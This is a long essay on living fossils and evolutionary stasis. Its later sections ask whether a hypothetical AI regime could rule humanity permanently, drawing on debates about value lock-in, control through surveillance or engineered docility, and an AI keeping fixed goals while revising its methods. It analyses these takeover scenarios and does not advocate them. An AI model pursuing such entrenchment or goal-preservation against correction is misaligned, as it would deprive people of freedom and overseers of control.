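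The nearest evidence is a 2007 study by Lee Hsiang Liow, who used more than 60 published datasets on fossil animals to test whether long-lived lineages have unusual bodies. Many of the datasets showed no difference. In those that did, long-lived lineages were more often closer to the average form of their group than short-lived ones were. This fits Sheldon's suggestion that the survivors are mostly generalists, but it does not prove that staying the same is safe, because a lineage with an average body may still have changed.

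The risk of standing still seems to come mainly from abrupt change. For the Permian insects, the researchers estimated a number that is 1 if extinction risk is the same at all ages and higher if it rises with age. In the calm periods before and after the crisis, it was 2.3 and 1.8, with margins of error that included 1. During the mass extinction it was 9.2, with a range of 2.4 to 18.7. The researchers speculate that the older lineages were adapted to conditions before the crisis. Tikhonov and colleagues found something similar in two milder extinctions among marine animals, about 282 and 245 million years ago. Only 12% and 14% of genera died out, but they included an unusually large number of very old ones that had survived earlier crises.

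### Why living fossils do not refute the Red Queen

A constant risk of extinction leaves some very old lineages by chance, as the birth–death models showed, so living fossils alone do not disprove the idea that species must keep evolving to survive. The marine database that Bornholdt and colleagues used lists about 37,000 genera, which lasted 27 million years on average. If all of them had the same constant risk and had appeared long enough ago, about 0.4% of them, or about 150 genera, would have lasted 148 million years, the age of the *Limulus* fossils from Poland.

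In the longest-lived orders, genera last about 100 million years on average, and at that rate 23% would reach 148 million years. But Van Valen's law does not explain why genera that old still look the same.

The Red Queen idea that enemies drive each other's evolution is hard to test with living fossils, because most of what hosts and parasites evolve never shows in the skeleton. Horseshoe crabs could have changed their defences against bacteria hundreds of times while their shells stayed the same. Stronger evidence against the Red Queen hypothesis would be a lineage whose defences had stayed the same for millions of years while its parasites went on evolving. Fossil shells cannot show this, though the immune genes of living species might.

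Living fossils, and the stasis that Hunt found in nearly half of his fossil sequences, count against a stronger reading of Van Valen's argument, in which every species has to keep improving its visible form. His argument does not require this, since a species could keep its place by changing its chemistry, behaviour or resistance to disease. Lineages also face rivals that improve at different speeds. A lineage that lives where few competitors and predators can reach it, as Darwin supposed the ganoid fishes did in fresh water, would need to change much less to survive.

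## Where have unchanging forms lasted, and what ended them?

Darwin thought that the ganoid fishes had survived in rivers and lakes because competition was weaker there than in the sea. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij has developed a broader version of this idea, which he calls escalation, in which competitors, predators and diseases drive much of adaptive evolution (Vermeij 2005, *The Jurassic and its place in the history of escalation*). If he is right, old forms should last longest where these enemies are few. Biologists have also suggested that isolation, constant surroundings, a wide range or a slow way of life can preserve a form.

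### Places with few enemies

Vermeij got the idea from shells. Many snails in shallow tropical seas have narrow openings, tight-fitting doors and sturdy ribs, which hinder the crabs and fish that try to crush them or get inside. Vermeij recounts in *A Historical Conspiracy* (2011) that snails from more than 200 million years ago lacked many of these defences. Loosely coiled shells, which are weak, were normal in the tropical seas of the Palaeozoic but now occur mainly where shell-breaking predators are rare.

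Predators also seem to have grown. Some animals drill through the shells of their prey. Science News' *Ancient attack marks show ocean predators got scarier* reports that the average hole widened from 0.35 to 3.25 millimetres over about 450 million years. The researchers examined 556 living drillers and found that larger drillers generally make larger holes. They found no sign that the prey had grown too.

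Several old body plans now survive where predators are scarce. Some sea lilies, which are relatives of starfish, spend their lives attached to the sea floor. According to the University of Michigan's *Escalating arms race*, these attached forms became less varied as predatory sea urchins became more varied, while mobile sea lilies increased in variety. The attached forms now live only in deep water. EARTH Magazine's *Predators may have spurred evolution of ancient brittle stars* describes archaic brittle stars, also relatives of starfish, that lasted in cold southern seas with few predators. Some brachiopods of the late Palaeozoic were large, grew fast and built reefs. The few hundred living species all grow slowly, and Vermeij places them in cold or hidden habitats.

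A lineage can survive in a cold, dark or barren refuge that doesn't suit it well, as long as it tolerates the place better than its enemies do. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) collects cases in which enemies keep species out of the places where they would grow best. Mussels grow faster and larger below the low-tide line, but predators eat most of them there, so dense beds form only between the tides. Some Amazonian trees that live on poor white sand do better in richer clay, but other trees outcompete them there.

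*Latimeria* may be an example. Off the Comoro Islands, it rests by day in caves on steep volcanic slopes, mostly between 150 and 250 metres down, and drifts out at night to hunt. Its very slow metabolism lets it live on less food than many faster fish need. But sharks live at these depths too, and without Cenozoic fossils we cannot tell whether enemies drove its ancestors to these depths or its ancestors had always lived there.

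Brachiopods in the San Juan Islands, off the coast of Washington State, fit the idea less well. *Evaluating neutrality and the escalation hypothesis in brachiopod communities* (Tomašových, 2008) examines large brachiopods there that live in shallow, productive water among many animals that could eat them. They were most common on rugged, undisturbed patches of rock, as an animal in a refuge should be. But they dominated those patches, which contradicts the view that they lose to other animals when competing for space. A refuge may therefore be less than a metre across and lie within a dangerous habitat.

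A lineage might also keep its form without escaping its enemies, if they push it in opposite directions. Vermeij and Roopnarine explored this with a simple game in which each of three species has one trait and pushes the traits of the other two either up or down. These six pushes can be arranged in 64 ways. For each arrangement, the researchers changed one species' trait and followed the effects. In three arrangements, all three traits kept moving in one direction, and in eight, two of them did. In the other 53, every trait either stayed where it was or moved back and forth. The game leaves out extinction and makes all pushes equally strong, so they cancel more easily than they would in nature.

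### Did seals drive the nautilus into deep water?

The best-studied retreat into a refuge is that of the nautiluses, which are related to squid and live in coiled, chambered shells. According to *How seals made Nautilus a 'Living Fossil'* (*Journal of Biogeography*, 2022), nautiluses lived worldwide 50 million years ago, but the few living species occur only in the tropical Indo-West Pacific, mostly in deep water. Biologists had usually attributed this retreat to changes in ocean currents and temperature. In 2019 Steffen Kiel and his co-workers found a fossil nautilus in Taiwan. While identifying it, some of them noticed that nautiluses had vanished from Japan and western North America when seals appeared there.

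*Seals, whales and the Cenozoic decline of nautiloid cephalopods* (Kiel, Goedert and Tsai, 2022) maps fossil nautiloids, seals and whales around the world. From the Oligocene, which began about 34 million years ago, nautiloids died out in the areas where seals appeared. The exception was *Aturia*, whose thin, rather flat shell suggests that it swam fast. It lasted until the end of the Miocene, about 5 million years ago. In some parts of North America, short-snouted whales also appeared just as nautiloids disappeared. At about the same time, layers of oxygen-poor water formed off the Pacific coast of the Americas, and Kiel and colleagues suggest that these kept nautiloids from escaping into deeper water.

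This evidence consists of coincidences in time and place. Kiel's team also found no reports of bite marks on Cenozoic nautiloid shells, which is awkward because many Mesozoic shells have tooth marks from marine reptiles. Perhaps seals could eat the animal without marking its shell, or too few people have looked for marks. *Aturia* fits the hypothesis, since a fast swimmer should be more likely to survive a new predator, but the team proposed this explanation after seeing which nautiloid had survived.

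Cooling is the main rival explanation. Clapham and Capone (2019), in *Uncoiling the role of climatic and biotic drivers in the Cenozoic decline*, had to estimate when six nautilid genera died out, because a genus's last known fossil almost always predates its extinction. The estimated extinctions clustered in two periods of cooling, one around the start of the Oligocene and one in the middle to late Miocene. Nautilids were common and widespread in the warm periods before them.

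Seals spread while the seas were cooling, so both explanations predict losses at about the same time. Today's refuge is in the tropics, where seals are scarce and the surface water is warm, so its location also fits both. The best test would be a region that cooled long before seals reached it, or one that seals reached while it was still warm. For now, the evidence for seals is suggestive, and seals and cooling may both have contributed.

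The nautilus's refuge in deep water has limits. In a tracking project described in the magazine Nautilus, living nautiluses stayed above 800 metres, because the pressure below that would crush their shells. They also moved up the slope to feed, although sharks and large fish hunt by sight in the brighter water. *An Unusual Occurrence of Nautilus macromphalus in a Cenote* mentions one caught at night in less than 5 metres of water. A later tracking study, also described in Nautilus, found that living nautiluses have different habits from their extinct relatives, so their way of life has changed even though the shell has kept its familiar form.

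### The tuatara and the rats

An island can protect a lineage, as deep water can, if its enemies cannot cross the sea. Before people came, New Zealand's only living land mammals were bats, and tuatara lived on the main islands. Polynesian settlers arrived in about the thirteenth century and brought the Pacific rat. Europeans later brought larger rats, cats and stoats. Tuatara died out on the mainland and survived only on small offshore islands.

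Rats eat tuatara eggs and young, and compete with the adults for insects. Biologists found mostly adult tuatara on islands that Pacific rats had reached. When conservation workers removed the rats from several islands, young tuatara became more common. This is better evidence than the nautilus maps because it compares the same populations with and without rats.

The tuatara's slow breeding makes the losses worse. A female lays eggs only once every few years, and they take about a year to hatch. Adults can live for many decades, so a population may seem healthy long after it has stopped replacing itself.

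Species protected by an island may also come to depend on it. Over millions of years without land predators that hunt by smell, selection did little to maintain defences against them. Similarly, in Frank's example of data storage, designers who can rely on spare copies choose weaker drives.

Isolation is also dangerous when the climate changes. Nautilus' *How Coastlines Shape the Extinction Risk for Marine Invertebrates* reports that shallow-water animals were more likely to die out if they lived around an island or along an east-west coast. Animals on a north-south coast can move along it as temperatures change, but the others would have to cross open ocean. The shape of the coast mattered most during mass extinctions and unusually warm periods.

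Isolation does not always preserve a form. Several of New Zealand's birds lost the ability to fly on the same islands where the tuatara changed little. The strange Swiss coelacanths lived in poorly connected lagoons. Ferrante and Cavin suggest that this confinement favoured the change, while life was still recovering from the mass extinction at the end of the Permian and many ways of living were open. Isolation seems to keep a lineage the same only where no new ways of living are open to it.

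### A bacterium deep in the rock

In surroundings that never change, the best form should not change either. The most constant habitats are probably deep underground. In 2008 researchers described a bacterium, *Desulforudis audaxviator*, that was almost the only organism in water from a crack 2.8 kilometres down a South African gold mine. It lives on sulphate and on hydrogen, which forms when radiation from the rock splits water molecules, so it does not depend on sunlight.

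Eric Becraft and colleagues (2021) compared the genomes of 126 single cells of this bacterium from Africa, North America and Siberia, and found them more than 99.2% identical. They argued that the populations had been separated since the supercontinent Pangaea broke up, between about 165 and 55 million years ago, and had hardly evolved since. The formula used for the coelacanths, *d*/(2*T*), gives about 0.04 changes per letter per billion years for a difference of 0.8% and a split 110 million years ago. That is about a fifth of the coelacanth's rate, even if the rate is calculated from the older date for the split between the two coelacanth species.

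Becraft and colleagues suggested that the bacterium has changed so little because it copies and repairs its DNA unusually accurately. Another possible cause is that it divides very rarely in the rock. If a cell divided once in a thousand years, only 110,000 generations would have passed in 110 million years, far fewer than in the coelacanth's line.

But the populations may not be that old. By 2019 Olga Karnachuk and colleagues had grown a Siberian strain in the laboratory, where it doubled in little more than a day. Its genome differed from the South African strain's by fewer than 800 single letters out of more than two million. The two strains also had nearly the same CRISPR regions, stretches of DNA where bacteria keep fragments of viruses that have infected them. Populations separated for 55 million years should have met different viruses. Karnachuk's team suggested that spores might have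 carried the bacterium around the world, although they did not rule out very slow evolution. Becraft and colleagues replied that they had found no sign that it could survive on the surface or tolerate oxygen for long.

Judging by the CRISPR regions, the lineage is at least as likely to have spread recently as to have gone a hundred million years without changing. If it did spread recently, its genomes are weak evidence of how long it has stayed the same.

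Constant surroundings explain little about why some animals have kept the same form. *Latimeria* lives in fairly steady deep water, but Cavin and colleagues, in their paper on the Texan fossils, point out that its extinct relative *Mawsonia* evolved just as slowly in rivers and brackish water. They conclude that the cause is more likely to be in the biology of coelacanths than in their habitat. Horseshoe crabs and tadpole shrimps have also kept their form in very changeable places.

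### Wide ranges and broad tolerance

A lineage that lives in many places can lose some of them and survive. If each region has an independent 10% chance of a fatal disaster in a million years, a species that lives in four regions has a 0.01% chance of losing them all in that time. But living in many regions gives no protection against a single event that strikes everywhere, just as having many genera doesn't protect a lineage if they are related and disappear together.

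Jonathan Payne and Seth Finnegan (2007) found that, over most of the last 500 million years, widespread genera of marine invertebrates usually survived better than others, even after allowing for how many species they had and how abundant they were. The advantage shrank in mass extinctions. Cavin and colleagues cite a similar finding that widespread land vertebrates survived better during the Triassic and Jurassic, but not in the mass extinction at the end of the Triassic. Ammonites may be another case. Everything Dinosaur's *Why did the Ammonites go Extinct but the Nautilus Survive?* describes research suggesting that a wide range protected some ammonites at first when the Cretaceous ended, but did not save them.

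*Mawsonia* lasted at least 50 million years, and only 24 of the 1,108 genera of ray-finned fishes that Cavin and colleagues examined lasted longer. Its fossils have been found in Africa, South America and Texas. Two of the 24 are the living gar genera, which were once much more widespread than they are now. Cavin and colleagues conclude that a wide geographic range helped *Mawsonia* survive, and suspect that the same was true of *Latimeria*.

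But a long life may have caused the wide range instead. At the end of the Jurassic, *Mawsonia* seems to have lived only in the centre of what is now Africa and South America. Cavin and colleagues think its range probably widened because the continents broke up and carried its populations apart. A genus that died out earlier would not have had time to spread this way. Widespread genera also leave fossils in more places, so palaeontologists are more likely to find very early and very late ones, which makes the genus seem to last longer. Gars have survived the loss of much of their range, which suggests that a lineage doesn't need to stay widespread to last.

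Lee Hsiang Liow found that widespread ostracods tended to last longer, in research that measured versatility partly by the range of places and depths a genus occupied. A lineage can gain a wide range by tolerating different conditions, as the Atlantic horseshoe crab, *Limulus*, does. *The Horseshoe Crab of the Genus Limulus* notes that it lives from the cold water off Maine to the warm shallows of Florida and Mexico, at temperatures from about 1°C to 30°C. It tolerates large changes in salinity, and eats clams, worms, snails, crustaceans and plant debris. One of its Asian relatives swims as far as 150 kilometres up the Hooghly River in India.

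In that study, Kin and Błażejowski argue that this strategy works so well that changes in the environment seldom require a new body. Their argument reasonably explains *Limulus* and agrees with Sheldon's idea that generalists stay the same. But it rests on one small group, and they partly infer how effective the strategy is from how long the animals have lasted, which is what the strategy is supposed to explain. A better test would compare how much the bodies of many tolerant and intolerant lineages changed over the same period.

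Even a tolerant lineage can depend on a particular habitat. Horseshoe crabs spawn on beaches, and their young grow up in nearby shallows. In parts of Asia, people have built over these places and caught large numbers of the crabs, and populations there have declined steeply.

### Slow lives

Some living fossils live and breed very slowly. A low metabolism lets an animal survive on little food, and a long adult life lets it wait for good years to breed. Slow breeding also means fewer generations per million years, and so fewer chances to evolve. *New perspectives on living fossils* (Lidgard and Love, 2023) reports that Lionel Cavin and Nadir Alvarez found evidence that long generations and pregnancies help to explain the slow evolution of the coelacanth's body plan.

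Long generations can only be part of the explanation, because even the coelacanth's line has had enough generations for a large change. Tadpole shrimps, which can mature within weeks, have kept their outward form for even longer.

A slow-breeding species is safe only while few adults die. Suppose that 2% of coelacanths die each year, and that females start to breed at fifty and need five years for each pregnancy. A female that reaches fifty would then live another 50 years on average and bear ten litters. If fishing killed another 2% of adults each year, she would live only about 25 more years and bear five litters. If the nets also caught young fish at the same rate, the chance of reaching fifty would fall to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of what it was. Together, these changes would leave each newborn female with about 18% of the litters she could expect before.

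By contrast, a fish that breeds at two and already loses half its numbers every year would have only about 6% fewer offspring under the same extra fishing. These death rates are illustrative, because nobody knows the natural death rate of coelacanths well, but the difference between the two fish would be large at any plausible rates.

People mostly catch coelacanths by accident. In the Comoros, they catch a few each year on lines set for other fish. Off Tanzania, deep nets began catching them in 2003 and took dozens within a few years.

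### How the ends came

Lineages that died out slowly usually shrank first. Nautilids lost one region after another over some 30 million years, a decline that an observer could have seen. The tuatara's clade also shrank over a very long time, but no one could have predicted from that decline when the mainland tuatara would disappear. As far as anyone knows, they were doing well until rats arrived, and then they vanished within a few centuries.

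We cannot tell whether some other lineages declined before they disappeared from the fossil record. Cavin and colleagues describe the last known coelacanth fossil before the gap in the group's record, a single bony lung from Morocco dating from the final few million years of the Cretaceous. It may have belonged to a relative of *Mawsonia*. Only a few other coelacanth fossils are nearly as young, too few to show whether the group was dwindling before the mass extinction. Ammonites disappeared at about the same time. Many scientists think they were already in decline, but they had been far more varied than the nautilids, which survived.

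Vermeij and Roopnarine reject the idea that other organisms are important agents of extinction. Their claim seems to hold when a species can retreat from a stronger enemy. Species can often survive such an enemy in a worse habitat, as mussels do between the tides. Pacific rats are a clear exception to the claim, at least locally, because the mainland tuatara had nowhere to go that rats could not reach. If Kiel and colleagues are right about nautiloids, oxygen-poor water closed off the same kind of retreat along the Pacific coast of the Americas. Enemies would then be most dangerous to a lineage already in its last refuge.

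Physical changes end lineages differently, because they can affect every refuge at once. That explains why a wide range helps less in mass extinctions.

### Small niches and dominant forms

Most living fossils take only a small share of the food and space around them, partly because biologists often use the term for remnants of groups that were once larger. But dominant forms that have stayed the same for long are also hard to find, if "dominant" means taking a large share of an ecosystem's resources or controlling how other species live.

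According to Ferrante and Cavin, two large coelacanths were the top predators in a community in southern China about a million years after the Permian extinction. The reef-building brachiopods also dominated their habitat. Neither group stayed dominant, although both have living relatives.

Crocodilians are the best candidates among large animals for an unchanging form. They have been important predators at the water's edge since the age of dinosaurs. Their role and rough body plan have lasted, but their size and skulls have changed a lot.

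The strongest candidates for unchanging forms are cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis. For more than a billion years, mats of them covered much of the shallow sea floor and built layered mounds called stromatolites. Some fossil cells look much like living ones, and the palaeontologist William Schopf coined the word hypobradytely for such extremely slow evolution. But their shapes are so simple that cells that look alike could have had quite different chemistry. Many palaeontologists think the mats declined because animals evolved that grazed on or burrowed through them. Some of the best-known living stromatolites grow in Shark Bay, Western Australia, where the water is too salty for most grazers.

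If that account is right, the mats dominated for so long because nothing could yet eat them on a large scale. They had this advantage over most of the shallow sea floor, whereas the tuatara had it only on a few islands, until rats arrived. Once grazers evolved that could eat the mats on that scale, the mats survived only in places the grazers could not reach.

Dominance may also make it harder for a species to stay unchanged. A dominant species holds the best places, so its rivals gain most by getting better at competing with it. It is also common, and parasites adapt fastest to common hosts. An animal that needs a lot of food is in danger when food becomes scarce everywhere. A dominant form might still be able to stay the same, but no animal or plant discussed here has clearly stayed both dominant and unchanged for a hundred million years.

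| Condition | Best evidence | Exception | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few enemies | Weak shells, attached sea lilies and most brachiopods now live mainly where predators are rare | Large brachiopods in the shallow, productive water of the San Juan Islands | A new predator arrives, as seals may have done, or the refuge itself closes |
| Isolation | Young tuatara became more common after people removed rats | The Swiss coelacanths and New Zealand's flightless birds changed a great deal | An enemy crosses the barrier, or the climate changes and the lineage cannot move |
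| Constant surroundings | Nearly identical bacteria deep under three continents, if they have been apart for as long as Becraft's team thinks | *Mawsonia* and horseshoe crabs changed little in variable places | The surroundings change, and the lineage may have little tolerance |
| Wide range and broad tolerance | Widespread marine genera outlived others for most of 500 million years | Gars have outlasted the loss of much of their range | A global event strikes everywhere at once, or people destroy the one habitat that the lineage needs to breed |
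| Slow life | Coelacanths breed late, carry their young for years and evolve slowly | Tadpole shrimps can mature within weeks and have kept their form | Adults start to die faster than they can replace themselves |

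## Could the people an AI regime ruled evolve out of its control?

A government that ruled the whole world would have no rival states, but its subjects would still have children, so the population would evolve. Writers who worry about such a government call the danger lock-in, where a state of society or a set of values, once established, persists for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about how people alive now might shape the distant future. One possible cause of lock-in is an entrenched AI regime, a hypothetical government, run by people or by AI, that uses advanced AI to make its rule last indefinitely.

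Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, responded to MacAskill's book on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. His post, *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, argues that as long as people or their successors reproduce with mutation and selection, traits that bring more offspring under the regime will spread. The rulers would then face subjects with a different psychology, and if the rulers were human they would evolve too. Miller took "permanent" to mean much longer than a few centuries, and asked for a plausible account of a regime that lasts more than a hundred generations, or 2,500 years at 25 years per generation.

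No regime has come close to lasting that long. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the longest so far at about a century, or four generations. It attributes the falls to war, internal resistance and failed successions. Evolution in the subjects is far slower than any of these, so it would matter only to a regime that had already survived all three. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a regime that lasts for millennia below 1%, but calls the estimate very uncertain. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. A thousand years is only 40 generations, so such a government could last that long even if Miller is right.

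### Would selection favour resistance?

Miller is right that the regime's subjects would change. But the change would weaken the regime's control only if resistance were partly hereditary and people who resisted had more children than people who did not.

Heredity is the easier condition to meet. Twin studies suggest that personality traits and political attitudes are moderately heritable, often between 30% and 50%. With a heritability of 0.4 and a selection gradient of 0.1, the response equation used earlier for body size gives a change of 0.04 standard deviations per generation, or 4 standard deviations over a hundred generations (about 2,500 years). The average person would then be as defiant as the most defiant person in 30,000 is today. With a gradient of 0.01, the total change is 0.4 standard deviations, which a ruler might never notice. A large change is therefore possible in 2,500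 years, but only if selection is fairly strong and keeps the same direction.

The condition about children is much harder to meet. Dictatorships kill and imprison rebels, often before they have families, and a successful revolt also frees those who took no risk. Selection would then reduce defiance. If a regime stopped the most defiant 1% of each generation from having children, the average defiance of the parents would fall by about 0.027 standard deviations, and that of their children by 0.4 times that, or 0.011. After a hundred generations, the average would have fallen by about 1.1 standard deviations, and people as defiant as today's top 1% would make up about one in 3,000.

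Miller's argument applies better to quiet cheating, such as hiding food or bribing an inspector, because the gains go to the cheater's own family. A population that had become very good at evasion might weaken a regime without rebelling. But selection can only favour evasion if evaders have more surviving children, and children are among the easiest things for a government to count.

A commenter named Jackson suggested to Miller that rulers could stop people evolving out of their control by genetically engineering them to be docile. They might also sterilise everyone, then grow children in artificial wombs or reverse the treatment for selected citizens. Either policy would let the regime decide which traits the next generation inherits.

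A regime might be able to make people more obedient by selective breeding, without engineering them. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding Siberian farm foxes for tameness, and his team let only about 5% of males and 20% of females reproduce. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups sought out human company, and by the twentieth, 35% did. The foxes came from fur farms, where earlier breeding may have made them easier to tame, and no one knows whether human obedience would respond to selection as readily. If it did, twenty human generations would take about 500 years, a fifth of the time Miller allows for his process.

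Human rulers have a more urgent problem, which Miller also raises, because talent and ambition get diluted in each generation. Suppose a founder is three standard deviations above average in the trait that won them power, the trait's heritability is 0.4, and the other parent is average. Their child's expected score is 0.4 × (3 + 0)/2, or 0.6 standard deviations. The dynasty would therefore lose most of its founder's advantage in one generation, long before its subjects had evolved. This is the old problem of succession, and another commenter accepted that it applies wherever people rule with AI's help.

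Jackson answered that a cure for ageing, or a way to copy a mind into a computer, would let one dictator rule indefinitely. He pointed out that Stalin and Mao kept power until they died. In *Weak point in most important century*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky adds that powerful figures could make many digital copies of themselves to monitor everyone else and enforce the rules. A ruler who never has to be replaced does not evolve, although a mind that lives for thousands of years might change its views through experience.

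### Miller's dilemma for an AI ruler

Miller's first argument made an exception for AI rulers that were somehow immune to evolution, but in the comments he doubted that any capable AI could be. He argued that an AI with locked-in values would be brittle, and its subjects would sooner or later stumble on tricks it could not counter, while an AI that adapted along with them would change its aims, so the original oppression would not be permanent. He compared the rigid AI to a cheetah that cannot respond to a gazelle's new way of escaping. He called this an intuition that "could easily be wrong" and said he would try to write a longer, better-referenced version. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) includes work from the 1990s on simulated pursuers and evaders that evolve against each other, but no later paper or chapter whose title suggests it is that longer version.

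The laboratory worms that died out when they could not keep up with evolving bacteria show that the side that changes less can lose. But the bacteria had shorter generations than the worms, whereas an AI regime would change faster than the people it ruled. If it revised its methods once a day, it would make more than 9,000 revisions in one human generation. Another commenter made this point by observing that people and other mammals do not seem to coevolve in any important way.

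During Mozambique's civil war, ivory hunters killed about 90% of the elephants in what is now Gorongosa National Park, and the share of females without tusks rose from about 19% to 51%. So a slow-breeding mammal can evolve in response to people within a few decades, provided that the killing is severe and a useful variant already exists. But this change did not end human control over elephants. The species that keep evolving out of our control, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics and insects that resist pesticides, breed much faster than we do.

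Miller also argued that long conflicts of interest in nature almost always produce an arms race, as between predators and prey or parasites and hosts. But very uneven contests end quickly, so we mostly see the ones that neither side has lost. Mainland tuatara did not evolve a defence against rats, because the rats wiped them out within a few centuries. Jackson's reply about surveillance relies on the same kind of unevenness. He argued that if cameras and mind-reading devices kept the regime far enough ahead, slow changes in its subjects' biology would make no difference. That is correct if the lead lasts, but Miller disputes that it would.

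A commenter named Lennart suggested that we already run something like a permanent totalitarian state for farm animals. Those animals have certainly evolved. University of Alberta researchers raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much. Breeding made the birds more useful to their keepers but no better at escaping. Miller replied that factory farming would not last thousands of generations either, because people will find ways to grow meat without animals. By the same logic, an AI that wanted our labour would find something more efficient and have no reason to keep us. He concluded that the real danger in such a case is extinction. His objection is good against a regime that keeps its subjects for their work, but weaker if the founders' ideology requires a people to rule, and in neither case do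 the subjects evolve out of the regime's control.

The dilemma's most serious weakness is that it treats aims and methods as one thing. A cheetah lineage that evolves a new way of hunting still hunts gazelles. Miller's own example of an adaptable government was the Chinese Communist Party, which he argued in the thread has changed its policies dramatically from decade to decade while remaining in power. Another commenter answered that the party's underlying claim to unlimited power had never changed. If both are right, a regime can adapt a great deal and stay the same in the respect that matters most to the people it rules.

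Miller's objection applies more strongly to 80,000 Hours, which suggests that digital error correction could keep both an AI's goals and its methods constant. Miller calls constant methods brittle. An AI that kept its goals and revised everything else would avoid this problem, if revising its methods never altered its goals. The next section covers whether exact copying could keep the goals unchanged.

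Biologists and philosophers also disagree about whether AI rulers would evolve in the ordinary sense. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication. They argue that intelligent planners who choose which systems to copy can choose obedient ones, so selection need not produce a drive for dominance. But they accept that AI systems that reproduced and competed without supervision could become dangerous as wild animals are. A regime staffed by millions of AI agents would therefore have to control its human subjects and also how its own agents multiplied.

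### A later answer, and a reader's objection

MacAskill returned to lock-in in 2025 with *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists developments that could make present choices last, including institutions that AI enforces, the first immortal beings, the widespread design of new beings, and lasting self-modification. The summary does not present them as an answer to Miller, but three of them would undermine his first argument, because immortal beings need no heirs and designed or self-modified beings have traits that someone chose.

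A reader of the same summary on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, thought that MacAskill had this backwards. Designing new beings is "like faster evolution", the reader wrote, and groups that lock themselves in will lose to groups that can still change. This is Miller's dilemma with rivals in place of subjects, and it is more convincing because rivals, unlike the regime's human subjects, could adapt as fast as the regime does.

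But it requires rivals. *What We Owe the Future* had already argued that a world with a single value system would put much less pressure on those values to change, in a passage that Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes. A regime that had absorbed every competitor could survive being rigid in ways that would ruin a state with neighbours. It would also lose something, as the cleverest reply to Miller shows.

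### How bodies control their cells

Jackson pointed out that multicellular organisms have controlled their own cells for hundreds of millions of years, although any cell might "rebel" and become a cancer. By Miller's reasoning, the cells should have escaped long ago, because they divide, mutate and compete. Jackson thought that controlling them had probably become easier over time, and that societies might likewise get better at suppressing dissent.

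Bodies prevent this partly because almost every animal starts as one fertilised egg, so its cells are nearly identical genetically. A liver cell that works for the body helps to pass on copies of its own genes through the eggs or sperm, and gains nothing lasting by multiplying on its own. Starting from one cell also leaves behind cancers that arose in the parent, since a tumour in the mother's lung does not get into the egg. If the egg itself carries a mutation that makes cells multiply out of control, the whole body inherits it and usually dies young, and the mutation dies with it.

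Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested this in 2011 with social amoebae, which live as single cells but gather when they starve. Some then die to form a stalk that lifts the others, which become spores, so they can spread. Because the cells come together instead of growing from one founder, unrelated cells can end up in the same stalk. When the researchers let the amoebae evolve in well-mixed groups, selection favoured cheating mutants that could destroy the multicellular stage. The team concluded that these mutants could not spread if each group grew from a single cell.

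Starting from a single cell doesn't prevent cancers that arise during life. A human body's cells divide roughly 10 million billion times. If a single mutation that occurred once in a million divisions were enough to cause cancer, a lifetime would produce 10 billion cancerous cells. Most cancers need several mutations in the same line of cells because several safeguards have to fail. Two of these safeguards came up in Frank's argument about decaying defences: the limit on how often a cell can divide and the self-destruction of damaged cells. The gut and skin also keep shedding the cells that divide most, and the immune system kills many of the abnormal cells that remain.

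Even so, about one person in five develops cancer, and it causes about one death in six worldwide. The immune cells that help protect against cancer can become cancerous themselves, as in lymphomas and many leukaemias. A few cancers have outlived the animals they arose in by spreading to others. One that spreads between dogs when they mate descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Another, a facial cancer that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting, has killed most of the animals in many populations since the 1990s.

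Multicellular life survives cancer because no lineage depends on one body. Most people who die of cancer have already had any children they will have, and each child starts from a single cell. Bodies with poor defences leave fewer descendants, so defences improve over many generations. Elephants have about a hundred times as many cells as we do and would get far more cancer if each cell carried the same risk, but they don't. They have about twenty copies of *TP53*, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while we have one. Jackson may therefore be right that control has become easier in some lineages, but it improved through the deaths of many animals whose control had failed.

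A single world regime has no such population behind it. Suppose it suppressed rebellion as well as a human body suppresses cancer, with a one in six chance of fatal failure in each century. Its chance of lasting Miller's 2,500 years would be (5/6)²⁵, or about 1%. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep the risk below 2.7% per century. As the first world regime, it would also have no earlier ones whose failures it could learn from.

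The subjects also differ from cells in that they are not clones and pass on their own genes through their own children, so they have reasons to rebel that a liver cell lacks. The most extreme of Jackson's suggestions, a regime that creates every child itself from genomes it has approved, is the closest political equivalent of a body starting from a single cell.

Unlike natural selection, designers can study the fall of ordinary states, simulate revolts and plan for dangers that have never occurred, and an AI regime might do this very well. It could also divide the world into many provinces and let the loyal ones replace any that broke away, which would restore something like selection among bodies. But the provinces would then compete with one another, and the regime would lose the safety of having no rivals.

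## Could an AI regime keep itself unchanged, and would it need to change to survive?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that an AI regime could keep its goals however its methods changed. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution with a fixed goal and give it the means to defend itself. The goal might be to keep political decisions democratic, or to make people revere a particular religion. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

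Finnveden and colleagues claim that an AI regime could feasibly keep itself unchanged, but say much less about whether this is likely. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could manage that by giving up economic growth and new technology. Their case also depends on people learning to build AI that reliably pursues its intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. 80,000 Hours puts a dictator's chance of success at about 5%, even if the technology allowed it and the dictator tried, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

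### Copying a goal exactly

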